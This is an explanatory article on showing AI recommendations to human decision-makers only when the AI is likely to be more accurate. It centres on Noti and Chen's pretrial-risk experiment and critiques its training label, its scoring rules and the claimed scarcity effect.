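# Showing AI recommendations to human decision-makers only when the AI is likely to be more accurate

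## What it means to show AI advice only in some cases

Selective display is a form of decision support in which a person makes every decision and a computer system shows its recommendation only in some cases. Most systems show it every time. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, gave participants cases like the following. A participant reads a short description of a defendant awaiting trial in the United States and estimates the risk that the defendant, if free until the trial, will commit another crime or fail to appear in court. The participant enters 60%. An AI model trained on past defendants puts the risk at 30%. A second program uses the description and both estimates to predict whether the model's estimate is likely to be more accurate than the participant's. If so, the participant sees the 30% and can adopt it, move part of the way towards it or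 ignore it. Otherwise, the participant sees no recommendation and the 60% stands.

The model's figure is the advice, and the participant's 60% is the initial prediction. The second program is the display policy, usually a classifier that researchers train on records of past human decisions. It has to estimate relative accuracy, meaning whether the unaided person or the AI is closer to the truth on a given case. Noti and Chen kept the model and the policy separate because a single system trained end to end might learn to slant its risk figures if doing so pushes people in a useful direction. A separate risk model is optimised only for its own accuracy.

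Here the person answers first, so the policy can use that answer to decide whether to show advice. But the person has to work through every case unaided, then reconsider whenever advice appears. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried the other order, in which the policy runs before the person answers. For each case they estimated two correctness likelihoods, the probability that the person would be right and the probability that the AI was right. They hid the AI's answer, but not its explanation, when the person's likelihood was higher. This order removes the need for an initial unaided answer, but the policy then relies on an estimate of how the person would have done, based on that person's answers to earlier cases.

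In either order, people may notice that advice is missing and infer something from its absence. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the rule for when the AI withholds advice from what users are told about that rule and how they experience it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that the wording of the message telling people the AI has deferred to them affects how accurately they then decide.

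### Why withhold advice at all

Showing people an AI's advice can do harm, even though they are free to ignore it, because they are poor at telling which advice to ignore. They sometimes accept advice that is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, and sometimes reject advice that is right, which is called under-reliance.

Noti and Chen analyzed data from an earlier pretrial experiment in which participants always saw the AI's figure after making their own estimate. In 36% of predictions, the person's initial estimate was strictly better than the AI's. In 32% of those cases, or roughly one in nine of all predictions, seeing the AI's figure made the person's prediction worse.

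*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), draws on 420 newer papers and finds the same pattern for generative AI, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The update leaves out the simple predictive models that most experiments on display policies use, so the older figures are probably the better guide here.

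In one experiment in the 2024 collection, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time, less often than if they had simply copied it. With the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, people identifying birds went from 81% alone to 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves on it. If this hypothesis holds, people need the most help telling good advice from bad on the tasks they are worst at.

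There are also reasons to withhold advice even when it is correct. Weighing a recommendation takes effort, and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this effort adds up over repeated decisions until experts stop engaging. Sometimes the information is expensive, as with an invasive medical test.

### Where a gain can come from

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions independently. The numbers are invented.

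| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

Out of 100 cases, the person alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 75. They give the same answer in 65 cases, 55 right and 10 wrong, and there advice can only confirm the answer the person already has. The choice to show or hide advice matters in the other 35, where exactly one of them is right, the person in 15 and the AI in 20. If the pair always settled on the better answer, it would score 55 + 15 + 20 = 90. No way of showing or hiding advice can beat that unless someone changes an answer both had agreed on. The usual goal is complementary performance, which means doing better than either party alone, so here the pair would have to score above 75.

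If the person sees the advice every time, and follows it in 8 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right and 5 of the 15 where only the person is right, the score is 55 + 8 + 10 = 73. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A perfect display policy would hide the advice in all 15 cases where only the person is right, raising the score to 55 + 8 + 15 = 78. It would still miss the other 12 cases where only the AI is right, because the person sees the correct advice and rejects it.

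Real policies also make mistakes, and hiding good advice costs something. Write *a* for the share of cases where only the AI is right and *b* for the share where only the person is right. Let *h* be the rate at which people accept the right advice in the *a* cases and *f* the rate at which they accept the wrong advice in the *b* cases. Compared with always showing advice, a display policy gains

*b* × *f* × (share of the *b* cases it hides) − *a* × *h* × (share of the *a* cases it hides).

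If the policy in the example hides 12 of the 15 harmful recommendations but also 5 of the 20 useful ones, it gains 4 points and loses 2. The total is 75, the same as the AI alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives real values for these quantities, pooled from ten datasets on subjects ranging from skin cancer to rearrest. The AI alone was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. The person alone was right in 13%, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Over-reliance therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, and under-reliance lowered it by about 14.

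On those averages, even a flawless policy of selective display would add less than three points if people kept treating advice as before. The gain would be larger only if over-reliance were worse or if people heeded advice more once it became scarce. Both are possible. Ma and colleagues point to evidence that people rely more on an AI's answer when they see it before forming their own, and Noti and Chen found stronger responses to rarer advice. The arithmetic also assumes yes-or-no answers. When people estimate a percentage, bad advice can move them part of the way towards a wrong figure, which does harm even if it doesn't reverse a decision.

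### Designs that look similar

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-AI teams by who produces the final answer. In assistance, the person gives the final answer and can use the AI's output. In combination, a formula or voting rule merges the person's answer with the AI's. In delegation, a program assigns each case to either the person or the AI, whose answer is final. Showing AI advice only in some cases is a kind of assistance, but people often confuse it with learning to defer, the best-known kind of delegation.

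The confusion is understandable, because the two rest on the same comparison. If all errors count equally, the best deferral rule hands case *x* to the person when

P(person is right | *x*) > P(the AI's best answer is right | *x*).

Learning to defer and selective display differ in what happens when the AI is likely to be more accurate. Under learning to defer, the AI's answer becomes the decision, and the person need never see the case. In the invented example, a perfect deferral rule would score 90 without anyone having to accept advice, and it would save the person a lot of work. Under selective display, the person still makes every decision, so the score reaches 90 only if people accept all the advice they see. Keeping the decision with a person is the appeal of this approach, and it matters where the law or professional duty requires it, as with judges and doctors.

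Nalisnick and colleagues show that a deferral rule has to identify the cases where each party is better, and that it cannot fully do so when the person relies on information the system does not have. Their example is a doctor who has treated a patient for years. A display policy has the same weakness, but asking the person to answer first should reduce it, since the answer reflects some of that information.

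A cruder rule hides the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence is low, without considering how likely the person is to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the person a 50% chance, a cut-off at 70% hides advice that would probably have helped. If the AI has an 85% chance and the person 95%, the same cut-off shows advice that is more likely to harm than help. Ma and colleagues tested this with 30 participants predicting incomes, looking only at cases where exactly one party was right. Comparing both likelihoods identified the right party in 76.4% of these cases, a modest improvement on the 66.7% from a cut-off on the AI's confidence. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, tested the opposite rule, which shows support on the cases where a classifier is most uncertain. Their objection, which applies to both rules, is that uncertainty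 measures how hard a case is, and advice does not necessarily help with hard cases. They instead estimate the benefit directly as the value of disclosure, which is the expected fall in the person's error from showing the advice.

The remaining alternative is to show every recommendation with a confidence score and let people decide when to rely on it, but the results have been disappointing. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of displaying confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one experiment in which people did better with scores skewed towards over- or under-confidence, and another in which scores helped equally whether or not they were accurate. Part of the reason may be that people have to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own, which selective display does for them. A score gives them only the AI's chance, so they have to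 estimate their own, and in a small study by Ma and colleagues, people's stated confidence bore no significant relation to their accuracy.

### The two standard test tasks

Most of the early evidence comes from two prediction tasks. The more common is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, or will break the terms of release before trial. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that recidivism prediction was the most used task in the field. It traces the interest to an article by the news organisation ProPublica about bias in the risk-scoring software used by American courts. A popular dataset is named after one such program, COMPAS. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the dataset's records from Broward County, Florida. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, including age, race, prior offences and current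 charge, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Other studies use different definitions and periods, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Noti and Chen's pretrial model, for instance, was trained on data from 47,141 released defendants, 29.8% of whom broke the terms of their release.

In the other task, participants judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The profiles come from American census records that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Participants typically see five to seven attributes, such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that median income in 1994 was $26,000 and that $50,000 fell at the 76th percentile, so always answering "below" would be right about three times in four. Experimenters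 can correct for this when they pick cases, as Ma and colleagues did by using equal numbers above and below the threshold.

Researchers keep using these tasks mainly for practical reasons. The true outcome is on record, so they can score every answer. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) lists further requirements that income prediction meets: ordinary people can reason about it, it is hard to do well without help, and each decision takes at most a couple of minutes.

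It also matters that neither the human nor the AI is much more accurate than the other. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports accuracy on the COMPAS data of 64% for laypeople, 65% for the COMPAS software and 68% for a simple statistical model. When two parties are similarly accurate but err on different cases, a display policy can improve many decisions.

The convenience of these experiments has drawbacks. Tsuchiya and Baba had to tell their participants that the income profiles reflected American standards of around 1994. Participants are also rarely the people who would make the decisions in practice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on when people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used novices. Noti and Chen, whose participants were online workers, acknowledge that judges and clinicians may respond differently.

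## Recidivism prediction: training a classifier to decide when to advise

Much later work on selective display builds on the pretrial study that Noti and Chen presented at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2023. The idea came from an experiment Chen had already run with Green, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In March 2019, they asked online workers to estimate pretrial risk under six conditions. Participants did best when they made their own estimate first and then always saw the risk model's figure, which they were free to ignore. Even then they did worse than the model, although they could have matched it by copying every figure.

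Participants could not tell when to trust the model. More confident participants were no more accurate than the rest. Each person saw a different set of 40 defendants, so the model was more accurate for some people than for others, but those who saw more accurate predictions did not rate the model as more accurate. In the pretrial task, no version of the interface led people to rely more on the model where its predictions were better, and in three versions they relied on it less.

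If people can't pick out the bad advice, a program might do it for them. Noti and Chen went back to the 2019 data to see how often the risk model was more accurate than the person. In 66% of predictions, the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the model's. The person was more accurate in 36% and tied with the model in 30%. Ties are common because both estimates come in steps of ten percentage points. The model was therefore more accurate in only about a third of cases, but the 2019 interface showed its estimate in every case.

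### Turning old predictions into a display policy

Noti and Chen built only the display policy and took the risk model unchanged from the 2019 experiment. The model combines many small decision trees and uses five facts about a defendant: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court. Green and Chen left out race and gender, as developers of such tools usually do. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the model ranks the violator as riskier about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is weak but comparable to that of the tools American courts use.

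Training the display policy required records of people predicting without help. Green and Chen (2019) had collected such records in June 2018 for *Disparate Interactions*, from a control group that never saw the risk model's figures. Noti and Chen used 6,250 of these predictions, from 250 people who each judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500. Courts had released all 500 defendants before trial, so their outcomes are known.

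Each prediction became one training example. The inputs were the description of the defendant, the risk model's figure and the person's figure. The target was a label saying whether advice would have been a good idea. Write *u* for the person's unaided estimate, *m* for the model's figure, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant violated and 0 if not. Then

label = 1 (advise) if |*y* − *m*| < |*y* − *u*|, and 0 (do not advise) otherwise.

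Suppose the person estimates a 60% chance that the defendant will violate, and the model estimates 30%. If the defendant does not violate, the person is off by 0.6 and the model by 0.3, so the label is 1. If the defendant does violate, the errors are 0.4 and 0.7, so the label is 0. Ties count as 0, since there is no point in showing people an estimate they already gave. In the training data, 33.3% of the labels were 1.

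Noti and Chen then enlarged the dataset in two steps, because the policy would have to work with live users rather than a fixed set of old answers. First, having checked that small changes in age barely affect people's predictions, they copied each defendant six times, changing only the age, by up to three years either way. That took the data from 6,250 predictions to 40,529. Next they simulated extra human predictions by sampling from a smoothed version of the answers people had given for each defendant, which doubled the total to 81,058. Neither step added any outcomes, so the labels still depend on what 500 real defendants did.

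They trained a random forest on this data. A random forest is a classifier that averages the output of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The forest had 400 trees, and every final branch had to contain at least 50 examples, which keeps the trees from fitting individual cases too closely. They chose these settings by 20-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into 20 parts, trains on 19 and tests on the other, in rotation. Near-copies of one defendant could fall on both sides of a split and make the forest look better than it was. The later experiment used new defendants, so its results don't have this problem.

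The forest estimates the probability that the model's prediction is closer to the outcome than the person's. The policy shows the advice when that probability is above 0.42. Noti and Chen chose this threshold because it made the policy advise on 33.3% of the training examples, the same share that had the label 1. The threshold therefore controls how often advice appears, without accounting for how much a given piece of advice would help.

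### The experiment

Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker estimated the risk for 50 defendants, drawn from the same 300 that Green and Chen had used in March 2019, none of whom had been in the risk model's training data. Participants saw the model's five facts plus race and gender. They earned $2 and a bonus of up to $3 for accuracy. The study assigned each person at random to one of five conditions:

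- *No advice*: participants never saw the model's figure.
- *Constant advice*: after each estimate they saw the figure and could revise, as in the best condition of 2019.
- *Random advice*: after each estimate there was a 30% chance of seeing the figure, unless it matched their own.
- *Learned policy*: the random forest decided.
- *Perfect hindsight*: the figure appeared exactly when it was closer to the outcome, which the program looked up.

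The conditions differed in their wording as well as in the choice of cases. With the learned policy and perfect hindsight, the message said that the participant's prediction was "likely to have high error" and advised them to improve it. With random advice, the message only stated the model's figure, and the instructions said that the program picked cases at random. Any comparison between the learned policy and random advice therefore combines the effect of better case selection with the effect of a more strongly worded message.

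### How often the policy chose correctly

Judged against the label it was trained to predict, the learned policy made the right choice in 74.1% of predictions, compared with 58.4% for the random policy. Always advising was right 42.0% of the time and never advising 52.5%, but those two figures come from other groups of participants. The people working with the learned policy made better first estimates relative to the model, so never advising them would have been right 62.5% of the time. The fair measure of the forest's contribution is therefore its gain of 11.6 percentage points over that figure.

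Noti and Chen also break the choices down, as shares of all predictions in the learned condition:

| | Risk model closer | Person at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 24% | 13% |
| Advice hidden | 13% | 50% |

The policy's precision was about 65% (24 out of 37), so roughly a third of the advice it showed people was no better than their own estimate. Its recall was also about 65%, so it withheld roughly a third of the advice that was better.

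### What it did to the final predictions

The study scored final predictions in two ways. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant does not violate and 0.51 if the defendant does. The linear score is 1 minus the absolute error, so the same estimate earns 0.70 or 0.30. The bonus used the quadratic score because only that score is "proper", meaning that people maximise their expected score by reporting their true estimate of the risk.

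| Condition | Quadratic, people | Quadratic, risk model | Linear, people | Linear, risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | 0.805 | 0.560 | 0.607 |
| Random advice | 0.755 | 0.800 | 0.578 | 0.602 |
| Constant advice | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.578 | 0.603 |
| Learned policy | 0.781 | 0.801 | 0.622 | 0.603 |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.825 | 0.803 | 0.653 | 0.604 |

The risk model's scores vary slightly because each group saw a different draw of defendants.

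People with the learned policy did better on both scores than people with constant advice, and Noti and Chen report that the differences are statistically significant. The difference on the quadratic score is small, 0.781 compared with 0.770. That cuts the average squared error by about 5% and is worth roughly three cents of a three-dollar bonus. The gain from no advice to constant advice was larger, at 0.051.

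The learned policy's gain of 0.011 over constant advice is as large as the difference between the 2019 and 2023 studies' scores with constant advice. In Green and Chen's 2019 version, with the same risk model and the same 300 defendants, participants scored 0.782, as high as with the learned policy in 2023. That doesn't undo the 2023 result, which comes from random assignment within one study. The 2019 study screened its workers more strictly, dropping anyone who needed more than three attempts at a comprehension quiz, and its unaided participants also did better, scoring 0.750 against 0.719 in 2023. Choosing when to show advice may help less when the people receiving it are more careful.

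There is a harsher comparison. In the 2023 experiment 32.6% of the defendants violated their terms. Someone who answered 30% every time, without reading a single description, would have had an average squared error of

0.326 × 0.7² + 0.674 × 0.3² = 0.220,

or a quadratic score of 0.780. The learned policy brought people up to about that level. Even the risk model is only 0.02 above it, because the five facts say so little about who will violate. A constant answer cannot rank defendants by risk, of course, and Noti and Chen report qualitatively similar results on other measures, including one based purely on ranking. Still, much of the improvement in the quadratic column could come from participants giving less extreme estimates rather than from telling defendants apart.

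In October 2026 Wolczynski and colleagues described the premise that withholding advice can improve performance as "now well established", and they listed this policy among the methods for withholding it. Their claim seems too strong on the pretrial evidence alone.

Noti and Chen treat perfect hindsight as an upper bound on what better training could achieve. People in that condition reached complementary performance, beating both the unaided participants and the risk model on both scores. But the bound is very loose. The program used each defendant's actual outcome, which no amount of training data could supply, since two people with identical descriptions can behave differently. The display also revealed that outcome, because a figure below the participant's own appeared only when the defendant had not violated, and a figure above it only when the defendant had. Anyone who worked this out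 could have answered 0% or 100% and been exactly right every time advice appeared. A realistic ceiling for a policy that uses only the description and the two estimates must be well below 0.825.

### What the label actually measures

The data that trained the learned policy contains a weaker form of the same giveaway. What follows is an inference from the definition of the label, and Noti and Chen do not report it.

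The outcome is always 0 or 1 and the estimates lie in between, so when the two estimates differ, the lower one is closer if the defendant does not violate and the higher one is closer if the defendant does. The advice gets the label 1 exactly when it is the closer of the two. The label does not depend on how far apart the estimates are or which was the more sensible estimate of the risk.

If *p* is the defendant's true risk, then

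- lower advice has a chance 1 − *p* of being labelled useful, and
- higher advice has a chance *p* of being labelled useful.

A forest that learned this perfectly, with its threshold at 0.42, would show advice that lowers the estimate for any defendant whose risk was below 58%, and advice that raises it only for those whose risk was above 42%. About 70% of released defendants don't violate, and the known facts separate them only weakly from those who do, so relatively few would have a risk above 42%. The policy should end up showing most advice that lowers the estimate and hiding most advice that raises it.

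A very simple rule would then do nearly as well as the forest. Take the rule "show the advice whenever it is below the person's estimate, and otherwise hide it". It is right on every tie, and on every other case where the defendant does not violate. The random condition gives a rough idea of how common ties were. Its program was set to advise 30% of the time except on ties and ended up advising 25% of the time, so about one prediction in six must have been a tie. If ties were equally common in the learned condition, the simple rule would have been right in about

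0.17 + 0.83 × 0.674 = 0.73

of cases. The forest managed 74.1%. The share of ties is an estimate from rounded figures, but any plausible value puts the rule between 72% and 74%. The forest may have learned little beyond the fact that most defendants don't violate.

The error rates fit this account. Noti and Chen treated an estimate above 30% as a high-risk rating. The false positive rate is the share of non-violators whom participants rated high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of violators whom they rated low-risk.

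| Condition | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Random advice | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Constant advice | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned policy | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Perfect hindsight | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Compared with constant advice, people with the learned policy wrongly flagged far fewer defendants but missed more of the violators. Showing advice less often doesn't alone explain this, because random advice appeared even less often and left both rates close to those for constant advice. In the perfect-hindsight row, the program applied the same standard as the label but had the actual outcomes, so it could show higher advice for the defendants who really would violate, and both rates fell. The learned policy had only predictions to go on, and "no violation" is usually the correct prediction.

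These rates are indirect evidence, and the more insistent message may have influenced them. Noti and Chen have released their data, so this could be tested directly by counting how often the displayed figure was below the participant's own.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Among 1,000 defendants with the experiment's violation rate, constant advice would lead to about 256 wrongly flagged people and 136 missed violators. The learned policy would lead to about 154 and 168, so about 102 fewer people would be wrongly flagged and about 31 more violators would be missed. Someone who thinks a missed violation is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongly flagged defendant should prefer constant advice. Calling everyone low-risk would produce 326 errors, all missed violators, which is almost the same as the learned policy's 322. These figures are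 averages, and the results differ between black and white defendants.

The problem also affects the figures that motivated the study. The reanalysis counts a person as strictly better than the model in 36% of predictions, but "better" means only that the person's estimate was closer to the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A careless estimate of 10% beats a well-founded 30% whenever the defendant happens not to violate. Some of the harm that advice seemed to do in 2019 was therefore due to chance, and no policy could have been designed to prevent it.

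### When the policy hides advice that would help

Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%. The participant's estimate is 10%, and the risk model's estimate is 30%, which is exactly right. Because the model's estimate is higher, it will be closer to the outcome only if the defendant violates, which happens 30% of the time. That probability is below the 0.42 threshold, so the policy hides the advice.

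The expected squared errors point the other way:

- participant at 10%: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25
- risk model at 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

The participant would do better on the score that determines the bonus by seeing the figure and adopting it. The label doesn't capture this because it records only whether the participant or the model was closer, not by how much. The participant's squared error is 0.08 lower than the model's when this defendant doesn't violate, and 0.32 higher when the defendant does. Adopting the model's figure would therefore usually increase the participant's error, but reduce it on average.

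More generally, the expected squared error of an estimate *e* is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*e* − *p*)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second depends on how far the estimate is from the true risk. If the model's estimate equals the true risk, moving towards it can only help. Under the quadratic score, hiding advice is therefore justified only when the person's estimate is closer to the true risk than the model's. Green and Chen found that their risk model was well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the defendants it rates at 30% do violate. Participants also had almost no information that the model lacked, apart from race and gender. If they had used the advice well, there would have been little reason to hide it in this experiment. A judge who sees the defendant in court may have information that the model lacks.

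The learned policy probably beat constant advice on the quadratic score because participants who saw advice less often followed it much more closely. Participants in the random condition also followed their advice closely but scored only 0.755, so how often advice appeared, and on which cases, must have mattered as well.

The linear score has the same flaw as the label. For the same defendant, the participant's 10% has an expected plain error of 0.34 and the model's correct 30% has one of 0.42, so the linear score favours the worse estimate. The expected plain error of an estimate *e* is

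*p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*),

which is smallest at *e* = 0 whenever the risk is below 50%. Under this score the best answer for most defendants is 0%, whatever their risk. A participant who entered 0% for all 50 defendants would have scored about 0.674 on average, more than people achieved in any of the five conditions, perfect hindsight included.

That makes the learned policy's best result less impressive. People with the policy scored higher than the risk model on the linear score (0.622 to 0.603) but lower on the quadratic score (0.781 to 0.801). Noti and Chen conclude that people with the policy performed about as well as the model, since the model was built to do well on the quadratic score. But a policy that mostly shows lower figures will push estimates down, and lower estimates raise the linear score even where they are wrong. The quadratic score is a better measure of how well people estimated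 risk, and on that score they would have done better by copying the model.

### Measuring the size of the benefit

The smallest fix would keep the 2018 records but train the policy to predict the difference between the person's squared error and the model's, rather than which of them was closer. The policy would then show the advice when the model's expected squared error is lower. In the example it is lower by 0.04, so the policy would show the advice. This still assumes that people adopt whatever advice they are shown, which can't be tested with the 2018 records because the people in them never saw any.

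Later methods go further in this direction. Giacchetta and colleagues, who describe this policy as close prior work, use decisions that people made both with and without the advice to estimate the value of showing it, so the estimate accounts for how people respond.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, build a person's response to advice into the training. Their method models how likely a particular expert is to accept advice that contradicts them, given the expert's confidence and the AI's. It then calculates the expected loss of the final decision, allowing for both acceptance and rejection, and weighs any improvement against the time the expert spends on the disagreement. If even the best available advice isn't worth that time, the system withholds it. The system can therefore withhold an accurate recommendation that the expert would almost certainly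 reject, whereas Noti and Chen's method would label it useful. The results come from real datasets combined with simulated human behaviour, so they show that the calculation works when people act as modelled, but not that real experts act that way.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, a later paper by Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), also drops the comparison between the person's accuracy and the algorithm's. It studies a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which facts to show a person so as to minimise the person's expected squared error. In its example, a doctor can order three tests, whose true weights in predicting a disease are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor's expected squared error is 0.14 with no tests and rises to 0.2525 with all three, because the doctor gives the first far too much weight. The best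 choice is to show only the second and third, which gives an error of 0.0925, even though the first test is the most informative.

The right choice here depends on the size of the doctor's misreading, which a label of 1 or 0 doesn't record. The model also allows the doctor to learn. If the doctor learned a test's true weight after using it once, showing all three tests would produce a loss of 0.2525 on the first patient and none afterwards. Withholding the first test would produce a loss of 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on each later one, so by the third patient its total loss would be higher than that of showing all three.

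## Recidivism prediction: how the people being advised changed

Advice can change the people who receive it, so a display policy trained on people who never saw advice may suit them poorly. Noti and Chen's experiment recorded every first estimate and revision, so readers can check how closely participants followed the advice and how their own estimates shifted over the 50 defendants.

### How closely people followed the advice

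Noti and Chen measured the response with a quantity called advice influence, which they took from Green and Chen:

influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

If a participant starts at 60%, sees advice of 30% and settles on 40%, the influence is (40 − 60) / (30 − 60) = 0.67, because the participant moved two-thirds of the way to the advice. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it exactly. Values fall outside this range when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it, but 86% were within it. A simpler measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of cases in which participants adopted the model's figure exactly when it differed from their own.

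| Condition | Advice influence | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant advice | 0.32 | 30.5% |
| Random advice | 0.77 | 68.3% |
| Learned policy | 0.81 | 73.5% |
| Perfect hindsight | 0.79 | 72.3% |

The weak response to constant advice is not unusual for this task. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 people to predict whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. Most participants had served on a jury. After each answer, they saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, with a note that the model was right 68% of the time, and could then change their answer. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. They adopted the model's answer in 340 of the 1,458 cases where they had initially disagreed with it.

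Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people respond more strongly to the advice. Neither telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended nor paying them for correct answers made a detectable difference. Paying them to agree with the model roughly doubled the share of answers they changed. These extra groups had only 20 people each, so smaller effects could have been missed. Still, if feedback and payment for accuracy do so little, it is surprising that just showing advice less often should raise its influence from 0.32 to about 0.8.

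### The scarcity effect

Noti and Chen attribute at least part of the jump to what they call a scarcity effect, in which people respond more strongly to advice they see less often. But under the learned policy and perfect hindsight, the message also warned participants of a likely error, which gave them a reason to change their predictions however rarely the message appeared.

The message in the random condition carried no such warning, yet influence was still 0.77. Influence was only slightly higher under the learned policy, which had both the warning and a better choice of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the warning can't explain most of the gap between selective and constant advice.

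Besides rarity, framing may have contributed to the gap, as Noti and Chen acknowledge. In all three selective conditions, the advice came from an "algorithmic assistant", and participants either accepted it or edited their prediction. Under constant advice, they saw the model's figure and could update their estimate or keep it. Making acceptance an explicit option probably leads more people to adopt the figure exactly.

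The paper's best evidence for scarcity comes from comparing people within the random condition, who all saw the same wording. By chance, some of them got advice more often than others, and those who got it less often followed it more closely. The frequency of advice had a correlation of −0.29 with influence and −0.23 with acceptance. Both correlations are statistically significant, but frequency accounts for only about 8% of the variation in influence and 5% in acceptance.

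The comparison covers a narrow range of advice frequencies. Participants saw advice on about 25% of defendants on average, and with 50 defendants each, chance alone would put nearly everyone between 13% and 37%. Noti and Chen note that the trend is steep enough to explain the whole gap if it continues in a straight line up to 100%, but that extrapolates far beyond the range the comparison covers.

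How often participants saw advice was also not entirely random, because the program never showed advice that matched the participant's own estimate. Someone who matched the model on 30% of defendants would see advice about 21% of the time, compared with about 28% for someone who matched it on 5%. People whose estimates are close to the model's may also find its advice easier to accept, so some of the correlation could appear even if rarity had no effect. Comparing only participants with the same number of matches would remove this problem.

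A cleaner test is to randomly assign people to see more or less advice. Giacchetta and colleagues did this by limiting advice to 30% or 70% of cases, and found no significant difference in how often people's answers agreed with the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions. Each decision had two good answers, and the AI always recommended one of them. One group received advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the series. The experiment measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

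Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2% after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Weighted by group size, overall acceptance was about 64% with either kind of advice. If showing advice less often made it more persuasive in general, the overall rate should have risen.

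Wolczynski and colleagues also found no sign that people trusted the AI's recommendations more when it sometimes withheld them. They favour the explanation that constant advice takes effort to weigh. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort with selective advice (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), while the others reported no change. But in the study's statistical model, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the experts' 15-point difference.

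The timing fits fatigue better than scarcity. When self-rated experts had given a wrong first answer, those with constant advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later. With selective advice, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. Withholding advice therefore seems mainly to have prevented a decline. However, the constant-advice group also met more disagreement. On two decisions, the AI urged them to switch to the other good answer even if theirs was fine. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that this made the experts less receptive, but that check included only 55 people.

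Noti and Chen similarly suggest that people get used to frequent advice and stop attending to it. Their participants judged 50 defendants in a row, which allows much more time for this to happen than eight financial decisions. The frequency of advice probably had some effect in their experiment, but its size is unknown and may depend on how confident people are in their own judgement.

### What people learned

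Participants' first estimates, made before they saw any advice on the defendant, also changed. Without advice, the first estimate was at least as accurate as the model's in 52.5% of cases. The figure was 56.8% with random advice, 58.0% with constant advice, 60.6% with perfect hindsight and 62.5% with the learned policy. This percentage rose significantly during the session only under the learned policy and perfect hindsight. As it rose, the learned policy showed less advice.

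The improvement was much weaker when measured against real outcomes. First estimates under the learned policy were better than those of unaided participants on both the quadratic and the linear score, but they did not improve consistently over the session. Noti and Chen point out that people were learning imperfectly from an imperfect model, and that 50 cases may be too few to show much improvement.

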